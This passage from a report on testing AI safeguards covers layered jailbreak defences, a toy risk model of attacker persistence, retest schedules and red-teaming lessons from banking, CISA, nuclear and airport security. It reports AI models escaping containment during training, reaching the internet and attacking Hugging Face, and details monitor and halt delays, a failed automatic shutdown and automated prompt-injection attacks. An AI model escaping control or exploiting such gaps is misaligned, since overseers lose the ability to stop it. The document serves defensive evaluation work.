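Finally, testers have to attack the whole stack, because layers can interfere with each other. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six layers separately, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of them. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. With a seventh layer added, the stack refused 83% of harmless requests, although separate tests had suggested it would refuse 60%. The models were small and from 2023, so the percentages won't apply to a frontier system, but a lab has no reason to assume that its own layers don't interact.

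The answer also depends on the attack. The seventh layer, a classifier that had looked by far the strongest, let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker and 19% from another that had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A measured correlation therefore applies only to the kind of attacker used to measure it. Layers can also share a cause of failure that testing with prompts would not reveal, like the single flag that switched off both blocking and logging on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Testers can look for shared causes by switching off one shared setting or service at a time and checking which layers stop working.

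### From hours of evasion to a level of risk

Even a good estimate of how long a safeguard delays attackers doesn't tell a lab whether the delay is long enough. Clymer and colleagues bridge this gap with a model of how many attackers would persist. For a given situation, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers keep going. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers.

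The developer calculates R for a world without the AI assistant and for a world with it. Only p(t) changes between the two, and the difference in R is the risk the assistant adds.

This example uses invented numbers. There are 100 attempts a year, each success does $10 million of damage, and the developer has promised to add no more than $10 million of expected damage a year.

| Attackers give up after | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
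|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 9 months | 10 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.8 | 8.2 | 1.6 |

1. Baseline risk. Without the assistant, 30 × 1% + 10 × 5% gives 0.8 successes a year.
2. Risk without safeguards. Experts estimate from tests of the model's capabilities how much faster an attacker would work with its help. This raises the total to 8.2 successes.
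3. The shift. The evasion-cost curve from the jailbreak tests shows how much longer the same help takes to get. Here it triples the time. An attacker with safeguards in the way has got as far after three months as they would have got in one month without them, so their chance of success is 2% instead of 10%.
4. Risk with safeguards. Applying the shifted chances to the same attackers gives 1.6 successes.
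5. The difference. 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 extra successes, or $8 million a year, which is within the promised limit.

On these figures, the safeguards remove about 89% of the risk that an unprotected assistant would add. The ten most persistent attackers account for $5 million of the $8 million in risk that remains.

### The guess about persistence

Nobody knows how many attackers would keep going for nine months. If ten of the attackers whom experts expected to stop after one month also persisted for nine, bringing the total to 20, the added risk would be $13 million and the developer would have broken its promise. If only five people persisted that long, the added risk would be $5.5 million. No amount of red-teaming could distinguish these cases, because testers measure how hard the safeguards are to evade, which doesn't show how long real attackers would keep trying.

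The model also assumes the assistant doesn't affect how many people try. If news of a capable assistant attracted 25% more attempts, with the same mix of patience, the added risk would be $12 million. The model treats attempts as independent, though a successful attacker may publish the method. And it assumes people give up after the same total time whether or not safeguards slow them down. Some would probably quit sooner out of frustration, while others might be encouraged by a partial success.

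Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and say that the developer should choose conservative values. They also use it to examine what happens if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. In their example simulation, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still need time to do the work. A developer that can fix the safeguard or restrict access within one month would therefore be in time, but one month could be too slow if the harm takes only days to carry out.

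A lab can make the guess about persistence less arbitrary. The Frontier Model Forum describes surveys and structured forecasting exercises for estimating how much time adversaries would invest, and sensitivity analysis to see which inputs matter most. A lab can also check its experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a test in which three of its estimates were replaced with false ones, with matching explanations, and given to an expert reviewer. The reviewer, who knew that the scenario might contain false values, leaned towards the original estimate each time. This is mildly encouraging about the review, but the reviewer and the team that made the estimates could both be wrong.

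Records of banned accounts provide some real data on how long attackers keep trying. Most of those attackers stopped because the developer banned them, so the time they had spent by then is the minimum they would have spent. Treating it as the time at which they gave up would make attackers look less patient than they are.

The other inputs also need evidence. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search, which is the baseline in the first step. They also warn against treating "no significant difference" between people with and without a model as proof of safety, since a small study could miss a large effect. They recommend testing instead whether the difference lies within limits the researchers set beforehand.

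### Measures that can become targets

The risk model covers misuse, but labs need more direct measures for theft and insider tests. Staff will learn to improve whichever number their managers track.

| Measure | What to record | How it misleads as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the attacker's first action until someone reads an alert | The team leaves out attacks that nobody detected |
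| Time to contain | Time until the tester can no longer continue | Analysts close the case after disabling one account, while the tester still has another |
| Cost to evade | Hours and money spent before the first reusable success | The lab hires weaker testers or defines success too narrowly |
| Share of paths checked | Routes tested, out of all known routes | The team drops difficult routes from the list, or splits an easy one into ten |

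Average detection time can rise when a lab's defence improves. Suppose a lab stages ten thefts and detects six of them, after two hours on average. It then improves its monitoring and catches two more, each after 20 hours. The average rises from 2 hours to 6.5, although the defence is better. Reporting the share of all staged thefts caught within 24 hours avoids this problem, because that share rises from 60% to 80%.

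The measured effort needed to evade a safeguard depends heavily on what counts as success. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's prototype test looked only for a single jailbreak that answered all ten questions, because one that answered some of them would also have revealed a worrying gap. His criticism is fair, since an attacker may need only three of the ten answers. A lab should report how many questions the best attempt answered. If testers ran out of time after 40 hours, it should report "more than 40 hours" and leave the result out of any average.

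How a test scores referrals to human review matters just as much. One of Yang's AI judges often sent an action to a human instead of deciding. If those referrals count as catches, the judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was the best in the study, but otherwise it missed 9.8% and was ordinary. Changing this rule reversed five of the study's conclusions. A team under pressure to reduce its miss rate could have its judge refer every action to a human, but this gives no protection if the reviewers can't keep up.

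The share of paths checked is the easiest of the four to inflate, because the team that checks the paths usually also writes the list. Someone else should keep the list, and the lab should publish the number of paths as well as the percentage. Even an accurate figure of 100% means only that somebody tested every known path. The tests may have been narrow, for the same reasons that a green heatmap can hide weak coverage.

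### One score or several

Some people would argue that a single effectiveness score does more harm than good, because an average can be unrepresentative of almost all the cases behind it. In the tests of AI agents in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), 105 of 1,050 attacks succeeded, a rate of 10%. But 28 of the 53 types of risk had no successes, while five types accounted for more than half of the total, and an attacker would concentrate on those five. Vaccaro and colleagues add that scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become more capable in general, so a company could present general gains in capability as progress on safety.

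A developer still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model. AISI argues that thresholds based on measured effectiveness make such decisions more transparent. Without a figure, somebody has to weigh the chance of a jailbreak against the patience of attackers privately, and nobody else can check the assumptions. In the example above, the risk model at least shows that the release depends on whether ten or twenty people would persist for nine months.

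The reply works for an estimate of risk from one stated danger, but not for a grade that averages several. Evaluators can add the expected damage from different dangers, because a dollar of damage is the same whatever caused it, but they can't combine effectiveness percentages this way. If a lab stops 99% of jailbreaks and 20% of weight thefts, the average of about 60% is misleading, because a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the jailbreak defences.

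A lab that publishes a risk estimate should give the range, the measurements behind it, and the assumption that affects it most. In the example, the developer would report $5.5 million to $13 million, depending on how persistent attackers are, instead of $8 million. Because that range crosses the $10 million limit, the developer couldn't honestly say it had met its promise. It would need stronger safeguards or better evidence about how soon attackers give up.

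## Keeping the tests running: schedule, triggers and repair

A risk estimate describes a lab's safeguards as they were when the testers attacked them. Engineers change the safeguards most days, and attackers try new techniques between reviews. The estimate stays useful only if the lab repeats the tests and fixes the weaknesses they reveal.

### How often to test

A company that says it tests "continuously" may mean anything from running a script on every software change to holding an expert exercise once a year. A lab needs to run different tests at different frequencies, since the tests that find the most weaknesses are too expensive to run every day.

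| How often | Kind of test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On every change | Automatic checks | Confirm that two machines that shouldn't exchange traffic still can't |
| Daily or weekly | Simulated attacks | Replay saved jailbreaks and harmless versions of known intrusion techniques |
| A few times a year | Expert exercises | Give outside testers a month to steal a dummy weight file |

Suppose a safeguard breaks at a random moment, the lab tests it every T days, and each test has a chance q of revealing the failure. On average, the lab waits T/2 days for the next test and another T days for each test that misses the failure, so the average delay before the lab finds it is T × (1/q − 1/2). With a daily check that has a 20% chance of revealing the failure, the lab would find it after 4.5 days on average, compared with about 55 days for a quarterly exercise that has a 90% chance.

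A script that sends the same request every morning will probably miss on Tuesday any weakness it missed on Monday. Daily checks like this are best at catching safeguards that used to work and have stopped, such as a detection rule that somebody disabled. To find a weakness in a safeguard's design, a tester has to try something new.

Expert red teams can also attack safeguards between launches, which lets them test changes the company makes after a release. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as ongoing work that isn't tied to any one release.

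OpenAI has also begun to automate attacks on its own research environment. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the company is investing in models that continuously test the research environment's boundaries with simulated attacks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November OpenAI had teams of models trying to escape from their isolated environments or reach the internet. Such tests need a second barrier to contain any model that gets through the first.

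### Events that should trigger a retest

Some changes make an old result unreliable overnight, so the lab shouldn't wait for the next date on the calendar.

| Event | Why the old result may not hold | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may be more capable, and may respond differently to old jailbreaks | Repeat all saved attacks, then give experts time to find new ones |
| A new access route, such as a product or a group of outside workers | The safeguards may not be running there | Send a harmless request that the classifiers should block, from an ordinary user's account |
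| A newly published technique | Attackers can copy it the same day | Try several implementations against each safeguard that should stop it |
| An incident | Something the lab assumed has turned out to be false | Reproduce the incident, then look for the same weakness elsewhere |
| A changed supplier | New people and software have a connection to the lab | Start a theft test from the supplier's level of access |

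Incidents at other companies should also trigger tests. Anthropic discovered that its models had reached real computer systems only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

A trigger works only if the testers hear about the event. The simplest way to ensure this is to require a recent test result before approving any new access route. Someone also has to watch for newly published techniques. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, so checking once a month is the minimum, but a jailbreak can spread on social media within hours.

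Some events don't justify a month of expert time. After a small update to a model, a lab might replay its saved attacks and call in the experts only if the results get worse. But a series of updates, each too small to trigger a full test, can add up to a system that no expert has attacked, so the lab still needs to run full tests on a fixed schedule.

### Three policies for acting on the results

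Running tests on time achieves little if nobody has decided what a bad result leads to. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer commits to three policies:

1. Test before deployment, and don't deploy a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold.
2. Keep testing after deployment. The red team goes on looking for weaknesses, drawing on black markets, social media and new jailbreaking methods, as real users would.
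3. Act before the estimated risk crosses the threshold, by strengthening the safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

The developer watches black markets and buys a jailbreak whenever its price falls below what a novice attacker might pay. It then adds the jailbreak to the training data for the next patch. The price also gives a rough idea of how hard the safeguards are to beat.

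The third policy depends on timing. Clymer and colleagues' developer promises to bring risk back down within a month of seeing it rise. An estimate that risk is acceptable today isn't enough to support this promise, because risk could cross the threshold while engineers are still working on the repair. The developer therefore forecasts risk a month ahead, on the pessimistic assumption that the safeguards suddenly stop working, and requires even that forecast to stay below the threshold. (The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need.)

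The time it takes to notice a failure has to fit inside the forecast period as well. Suppose the forecast covers 30 days, and the lab needs 2 days to reproduce a failure and update its risk estimate, 10 to repair the safeguard and 4 to confirm the repair. These steps take 16 days, which leaves 14 to notice the failure, so the lab has to test at least every two weeks. If it tested every 30 days, a failure that began just after one test could last 46 days, 16 days longer than the forecast covers. A test that might miss the failure would have to run more often.

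Restricting access is much faster than repairing a classifier. A lab that can restrict access within hours can leave more time between tests, but doing so cuts off paying customers, and the lab should rehearse the procedure before relying on it. The third policy is harder to apply to theft, since restricting access does nothing about a copy of the model that has already been stolen.

Real commitments are looser than the example. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists the company's public safety goals, promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but adds that "we cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The caveat is honest, since nobody can know what attackers will invent. But it means Anthropic could keep its promise, with as many tests and classifiers as before, while the risk rose past any given threshold, whereas the third policy would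 require it to act.

OpenAI has moved the first policy to an earlier stage. Its 2026 escapes happened during training and evaluation, before there was any deployment to approve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that labs should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's models and their safeguards must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release.

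### OpenAI's alert and halt rules

The rules OpenAI published in August set two 30-minute limits. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* uses stronger wording, reporting that responders are "required" to pause.

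The best part of the rule is its default, which requires a responder who is unsure to stop the work. In most companies, the responder would let it continue while investigating.

An incident tested these rules about a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to halt the run by hand. The August rule presumably applied to this alert, in which case the teams exceeded their 30-minute limit by about two hours.

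IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet and monitoring did detect it, so OpenAI would have passed a drill that ended when the alert went out. But detecting an escape doesn't stop it, and neither assumption covered what happened after the alert.

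In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The software checks a job's permission each time the job asks a model for more output, but a cancelled job can keep going until its stored permission runs out. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. The system covers all its frontier research jobs, while the models that serve customers have separate emergency procedures.

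The 35-second halt is only the last step in stopping a model. If the alert and the responders each took their full 30 minutes, a model could run for about an hour after monitoring first detected a problem, and making the halt instant would shorten that by 1%. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's system now pauses work automatically if a model reaches the internet, which addresses part of the longer delay. But an automatic shutdown failed in September, so the time worth measuring is from a staged escape to the model's last output, with nobody warned in advance.

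The new system also blocks output if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it. A lab can test this by switching the system off and checking that jobs stop. But any fault in the system halts all frontier research, which gives engineers a reason to build a way around it, so the test should include a search for bypasses.

### Anthropic's dated targets

Anthropic's roadmap sets deadlines for two improvements in testing and investigation, along with wider security goals. Its log of changes runs to May 2026.

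| Goal | Target date | Changes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None |
| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | None to the date; resources moved here from the research projects below |
| First phase of "moonshot" security research | 30 September 2026 | Postponed from 15 May |
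| Report on how data retention could improve safeguards | None now | Completed in March; no follow-up goal |

The log records two completed goals: the data retention report and the selection and launch of the moonshot projects. Neither involved testing a safeguard. The two goals that concern testing and investigation are due at the start of January 2027.

Anthropic says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious just because it can't achieve them. The delay to the moonshot research seems consistent with this, because the company moved the resources to more immediate security work and said so. Dropping the follow-up on data retention is harder to judge. Anthropic said a major project was already under way and didn't need a deadline, but outsiders no longer have a date to check progress against.

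Anthropic wants a red-teaming method, probably heavily automated, that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty do together. It hopes the method will eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored attackers. The roadmap doesn't specify how to compare the method with the bug bounty. A fair comparison would test both on the same version of the safeguards, with the same forbidden questions, and count the distinct jailbreaks that each finds and the other misses.

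OpenAI has already published a similar result. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models with prompt injection. In a replica of an earlier contest, the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, but UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch. The results don't conflict, because jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, but they are a reason not to read "better than humans" too broadly. If Anthropic meets its target, the significance of that result will depend on which attacks it counted.

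For investigations, Anthropic wants a system that looks for patterns across many users with little or no human involvement, at first only for possible cyberattacks on some of its products. It could test the system on closed cases by providing the logs from before investigators discovered the activity and counting how many of the accounts in each case the system finds. The test should exclude cases that developers used to build the system.

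### Confirming a repair

When a test breaks a safeguard, one named person with the authority to change that safeguard should be responsible for the repair, even if the faulty part belongs to a supplier. Otherwise a finding that involves two teams can stay open for months while each waits for the other. The tester who found the problem, or someone else with no stake in the repair deadline, should decide when the finding is closed, not the person responsible for the repair.

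Confirming the repair takes four checks:

1. Repeat the attack on the unrepaired version. If it no longer works there, the test has broken, and a good result on the repaired version would mean nothing.
2. Repeat it on the repaired version, in the configuration that is going live.
3. Try variations, with enough time for the tester to adapt.
4. Run ordinary work through the safeguard, to see whether the repair blocks legitimate use.

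Labs don't always complete the second check. After UK AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

After the September escape, OpenAI set itself conditions close to the second and third checks. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company would not resume training until it had validated that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming of the whole system. The pause lasted until 1 October. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also decided to start a fresh run rather than continue training the model that had escaped. Closing the gap would have contained that model without changing what it had learned to do.

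Kahn takes the escape as a sign that the improvements OpenAI announced in August were insufficient. That is clearly right for containment, since OpenAI had spent weeks hardening and red-teaming its research environments and a model still found a gap five weeks after the announcement. The monitoring improvements worked better, since the alert came quickly.

An attack should stay in the test set after its repair is confirmed. For example, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of prompt injection called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. In OpenAI's tests, these succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the old attacks let OpenAI see that the repair had worked but was incomplete. At a success rate of 9%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would still have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once.

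A lab should save each attack's general method as well as its exact wording, because a model can learn to reject one prompt without resisting the idea behind it. It should also keep some attacks out of training. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI measured this rate in settings it had kept out of training, which makes the result more informative, though a different attacker might do much better. Attacks that have failed for years can move from the daily run to the monthly one, but the lab shouldn't delete them, because an engineer who restores an old setting can bring back an old weakness.

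### What it costs

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (used to run models, not train them) that it monitors. The Next Web notes in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored 30% of the total, the overhead would be 6% of its total compute; at 80%, it would be 16%. The Next Web also reports that customers won't pay for the monitoring.

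Staff time is harder to predict. Suppose the monitoring produces ten false top-priority alerts a week, and each takes three people half an hour. That is only 15 hours of work a week. The larger problem is that after 500 false alarms in a year, the responders will expect the next one to be false too. OpenAI's default of pausing helps, but every unnecessary pause wastes expensive computing time, so responders will feel pressure to call an alert conclusively false when it isn't. A lab can measure this by staging violations and counting how many the responders dismiss.

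Tests can also find weaknesses faster than engineers can fix them. If tests reveal 20 weaknesses a month and engineers can fix 15, the lab will have 60 open findings after a year, and more tests would only lengthen the list. The lab should then move people from testing to repair, or restrict the systems with the worst findings until engineers fix them.

Stopped work is the largest expense. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run on hold. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again in September, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Much of the expense came from finding weaknesses late, after agents had already exploited them. When a closed environment fails a two-minute check before a run,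 the run is delayed by an afternoon. This is a strong reason to fund the cheap, frequent tests first.

Expert exercises are harder to justify by savings, because most of them won't prevent an identifiable incident. A lab that can afford only a few should use them to test safeguards whose failure it can't undo, especially those protecting the model weights, and use automatic checks for safeguards it can repair the next day.

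## How well such testing has worked in other fields

Other fields have run attack exercises for much longer than AI developers have, and their results can help a lab decide how many to pay for. These exercises nearly always find weaknesses. There is much less evidence that defences improve afterwards, mostly because few programmes publish the results of repeat tests.

### Attack tests of banks

British financial regulators have used attack tests called CBEST for more than a decade. Intelligence specialists decide which attackers pose a plausible and severe threat to a particular firm, and testers then attack the firm's live systems as those attackers would. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which the testers played state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

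The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. ATT&CK has only 15 tactics, so the total must include many repeats. Outsiders can't work out a success rate because the regulators didn't say how many attempts failed, and they can't tell whether 36 is better or worse than before because this was the first such count.

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) listed weaknesses including passwords in plain text, accounts with too much access, unpatched systems, networks with too few internal barriers, monitoring that missed data leaving the firm, and staff who fell for phishing. The 2025 findings include all of these, as well as helpdesks that did little to check who was calling.

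Each year's findings may come from different firms, so this repetition doesn't prove that firms ignore their results. The regulators suspect that weaknesses recur partly because firms make quick fixes. A firm can delete one plain-text password without asking why an administrator needed to write it down, and another will appear. The regulators now advise firms to check that a repair works in practice and to use a different testing company each time. They would have to publish how often the same firm repeats a failure to show whether this advice helps.

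Firms also rated their own threat intelligence above target in every category, while their testers were finding passwords on shared drives. Even an honest self-assessment can miss weaknesses that a tester would find in a week.

The EU's equivalent, TIBER-EU, dates from 2018. Tests were voluntary until the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, required them for significant financial firms. According to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar that March, certain banks must now have a test every three years, and about 80 banking groups had received notice of one. Buuri (2026), in *DORA and TLPT testing*, a lecture from the Bank of Finland, sets out the timetable:

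1. The firm prepares for up to six months.
2. Specialists spend four to six weeks gathering intelligence and writing scenarios.
3. Testers attack for at least 12 weeks.
4. Over the next ten weeks, attackers and defenders go through the attacks together.
5. The firm has eight more weeks to finish its reports.

The whole project takes 12 to 18 months. Only a small control team at the firm knows about it, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* confirms that the defenders don't know. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account or a hint about the network, because a real attacker would have more time. Buuri lists waiting too long to accept this help among testers' common blunders. The help lets them test the inner defences even when the outer ones hold, but the final report has to show which steps needed it, or readers will think the testers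 got all the way in alone.

Much less is public about what these tests find. The *TIBER Short Read*, from the Dutch and German central banks (DNB and Bundesbank), explains that nobody passes or fails and that firms may share their findings anonymously. This probably makes firms more candid, but it leaves outsiders with anecdotes. Sinn (2022), of the Bundesbank, gives three examples of problems that testing can find even when a firm's written policies are good: somebody didn't pass on an alert, an administrator kept a password in plain text, and a system had missed a patch. All three are failures of operation rather than design. A Danish official at the Eurofi seminar credited the tests with improving resilience across the financial sector, but the seminar summary has no figures to support this.

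### Spending after a stress test

The best evidence that supervised testing changes what organisations do comes from a milder kind of test that involves no actual attack. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied the European Central Bank's 2024 cyber stress test of 109 banks. Each bank answered 395 questions about how it would respond to and recover from a successful attack, and 28 also had inspections and a live test of restoring systems from backups.

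The researchers first estimated each bank's expected cybersecurity spending from its risks, complexity, staffing and finances. They called a bank a laggard if its spending in 2020 and 2021, relative to that estimate, was in the lower half of the group. After the ECB announced the test in March 2023, laggards' spending rose by about 81% relative to the other banks. The rise was concentrated among laggards that supervisors examined closely. The ECB published no individual results and attached no direct capital penalty, so the prospect of close examination seems to have been enough to make these banks spend more.

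Other explanations are possible. Some laggards may have been between big projects in 2020 and 2021 and would have caught up anyway. Abidi and colleagues found no difference in trends before the announcement, but they left out the year just before it, 2022, in case banks were already anticipating the test. Banks were also preparing for DORA at the time, and those furthest behind had the most to do. One measure of how closely supervisors examined a bank was the severity of their findings, and a bank with worse findings also has more to fix.

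Spending is only a step towards better defences. *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, the researchers' summary of the work, says that laggards later reported fewer significant incidents, but acknowledges that incentives to report may also have changed.

There appears to be no published controlled study that compares how well later attacks succeed against similar organisations with and without attack tests like CBEST and TIBER.

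### How long CISA's testers stayed inside

CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, tests organisations' defences by attacking them, either under legal authority or at the organisations' request. It publishes unusually detailed accounts of some of these tests.

| Organisation | Length of test | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Large critical infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Three months | Nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response |
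| Federal agency, 2023 | About eight months, the last three in cooperation with the defenders | Scattered signs, but no apparent active investigation after five months |
| Another critical infrastructure organisation | About three months | Much of the activity on Linux systems, after CISA had reported the flaw it used to get in |

CISA (2023) describes the first test, in which the team gained lasting access and moved through a network spread over several sites. *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught* (The Record, 2023) reports that the organisation had a mature security programme. Trying to provoke a response is a good way to end such a test, because if the testers make their activity easier to notice in stages, the organisation learns how noticeable an intruder has to be before somebody reacts.

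CISA (2024) describes a test of a federal agency that had no advance notice. The testers got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through phishing, then took full control of the agency's Windows network and crossed into a partner organisation. They went undetected for five months and might have stayed undetected for longer if they had not identified themselves to the agency.

The agency's security software had detected several of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload, but the defenders didn't always review those alerts as part of their daily work. System administrators also spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the security centre knowing. The agency needed someone to read its existing alerts, and another detection product would have helped little.

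The agency's defenders had done well against their internal red team for years, apparently because they had learned to recognise the particular techniques it relied on. CISA's team used different techniques and avoided nearly all of the agency's detections. When the defenders found one of the CISA team's tools, they wrote rules that caught several similar files but missed the team's six other systems for controlling infected machines.

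In the third test, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the team sent phishing messages to 13 people. One of them ran the malicious files, but a technical safeguard that the team hadn't known about blocked the attack. The testers then found a web shell, a small program for running commands on a server from outside. It was probably left by outside researchers whom the organisation had earlier invited to look for flaws. A lab that runs a bug bounty should check what the participants leave behind.

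The defenders started looking only after CISA reported the flaw, but then did fairly well. They declared an incident a week after the report and, over several weeks, cut the team back to four machines, although the team still reached some sensitive systems. A lab that uses such a test to measure detection should end the measurement when it gives the defenders a hint, and report separately what they find afterwards.

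There is some evidence that the federal agency repaired its defenses. It removed more than 30% of its Windows service accounts (accounts that software uses), changed most of the remaining passwords and rebuilt whole clusters of servers. CISA says response times to known techniques improved measurably during the agency's weekly meetings with CISA's testers, but gives no figures. By then the defenders knew they were under attack and by whom, so a second unannounced test a year later would be much better evidence.

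Three tests can't show how often testers go unnoticed, especially as CISA chooses which ones to publish.

### Product tests and simulation vendors

A lab that buys detection software can also consult public tests of it. In MITRE's product evaluations, staff imitate a known hacking group's attack step by step and publish what each product recorded. Vendors volunteer and pay to take part, and in most rounds they have known in advance which group MITRE would imitate. MITRE doesn't rank the products, so several vendors can each claim to have done best in the same round.

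Shen and colleagues reanalysed several years of these results in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024). They used the links between steps, such as shared files and processes, to judge how much of the attack an analyst could piece together, rather than only counting detected steps. Two products might each detect eight steps out of ten, for example. If one missed the first and last steps, the analyst would still see a connected intrusion, but if the other missed two in the middle, the analyst might see three seemingly unrelated events and dismiss them all.

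The evaluations find gaps, and vendors can improve their products between rounds. But a vendor that prepares for a named group may improve mostly against that group. MITRE also didn't measure false alarms until 2024. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round, so buyers can't use its results to compare them with the vendors that took part. There is still no settled definition of "coverage" of a technique, and *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) lists this among the questions for MITRE's research this year.

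Breach-and-attack simulation produces far more data, nearly all of it from companies that sell the simulations. One of them, Picus Security, based its *Blue Report 2025* on more than 160 million simulated attacks on its customers' systems. The customers' defences blocked 62% of the attacks, down from 69% a year earlier, and only 3% of attempts to take data out.

Picus's customers chose to buy a testing product, so they may be more careful than other companies, or more worried. A few that run simulations all day could account for most of the total. The fall from 69% to 62% could mean that defences got worse, that Picus added harder attacks, or that it gained less prepared customers. Picus also benefits from bad results because it sells the tests.

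A blocked simulation shows only that one harmless version of a technique failed against one configuration on one day. The defence may have recognised the simulator's files rather than the behaviour. An unblocked simulation doesn't prove that the defence would miss a real theft, because sending fake data to a harmless address may not look like theft. The most useful figure for a lab is the change in its own results when it repeats the same simulations, which can reveal a safeguard that has stopped working.

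### Nuclear plants and airports

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock armed attacks on commercial nuclear plants at least once every three years. The attackers carry laser weapons and try to reach a set of equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. In the 1990s, an earlier version of the programme found significant weaknesses at 27 of the first 57 plants it tested, even though the plants knew the date months ahead. The commission has reported far fewer failures since then. The tests probably contributed to the decline, but the country also spent heavily on guarding the plants after the attacks of September 2001, and nobody can separate the two effects.

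Advance notice can ruin such a test. In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee won all four of their mock battles, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The Energy Department's inspector general later found that two people on the guards' side had seen the simulations beforehand, and called the results tainted and unreliable. The leak was discovered because someone became suspicious when the guards did better than predicted. An AI lab should investigate surprisingly good results as well as bad ones.

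Airport tests have had the opposite problem, in that they revealed very poor screening but led to little improvement. In 2015, leaked findings showed that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Even allowing for the small sample, the true detection rate was probably below about 12%. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) replaced its acting head and retrained its screeners. Two years later, news reports put the failure rate in a new round of tests at around 80%. Screening may have improved slightly, or the new tests may have been easier.

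The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that TSA staff had submitted nine vulnerabilities found in covert tests to a formal process for fixing them, which the agency had set up in 2015. By September 2018, the process had resolved none of them. The tests had found vulnerabilities, but nobody with the power to change the equipment or procedures had a deadline for doing so.

### A popular safeguard that barely worked

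Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a test of this practice at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months.

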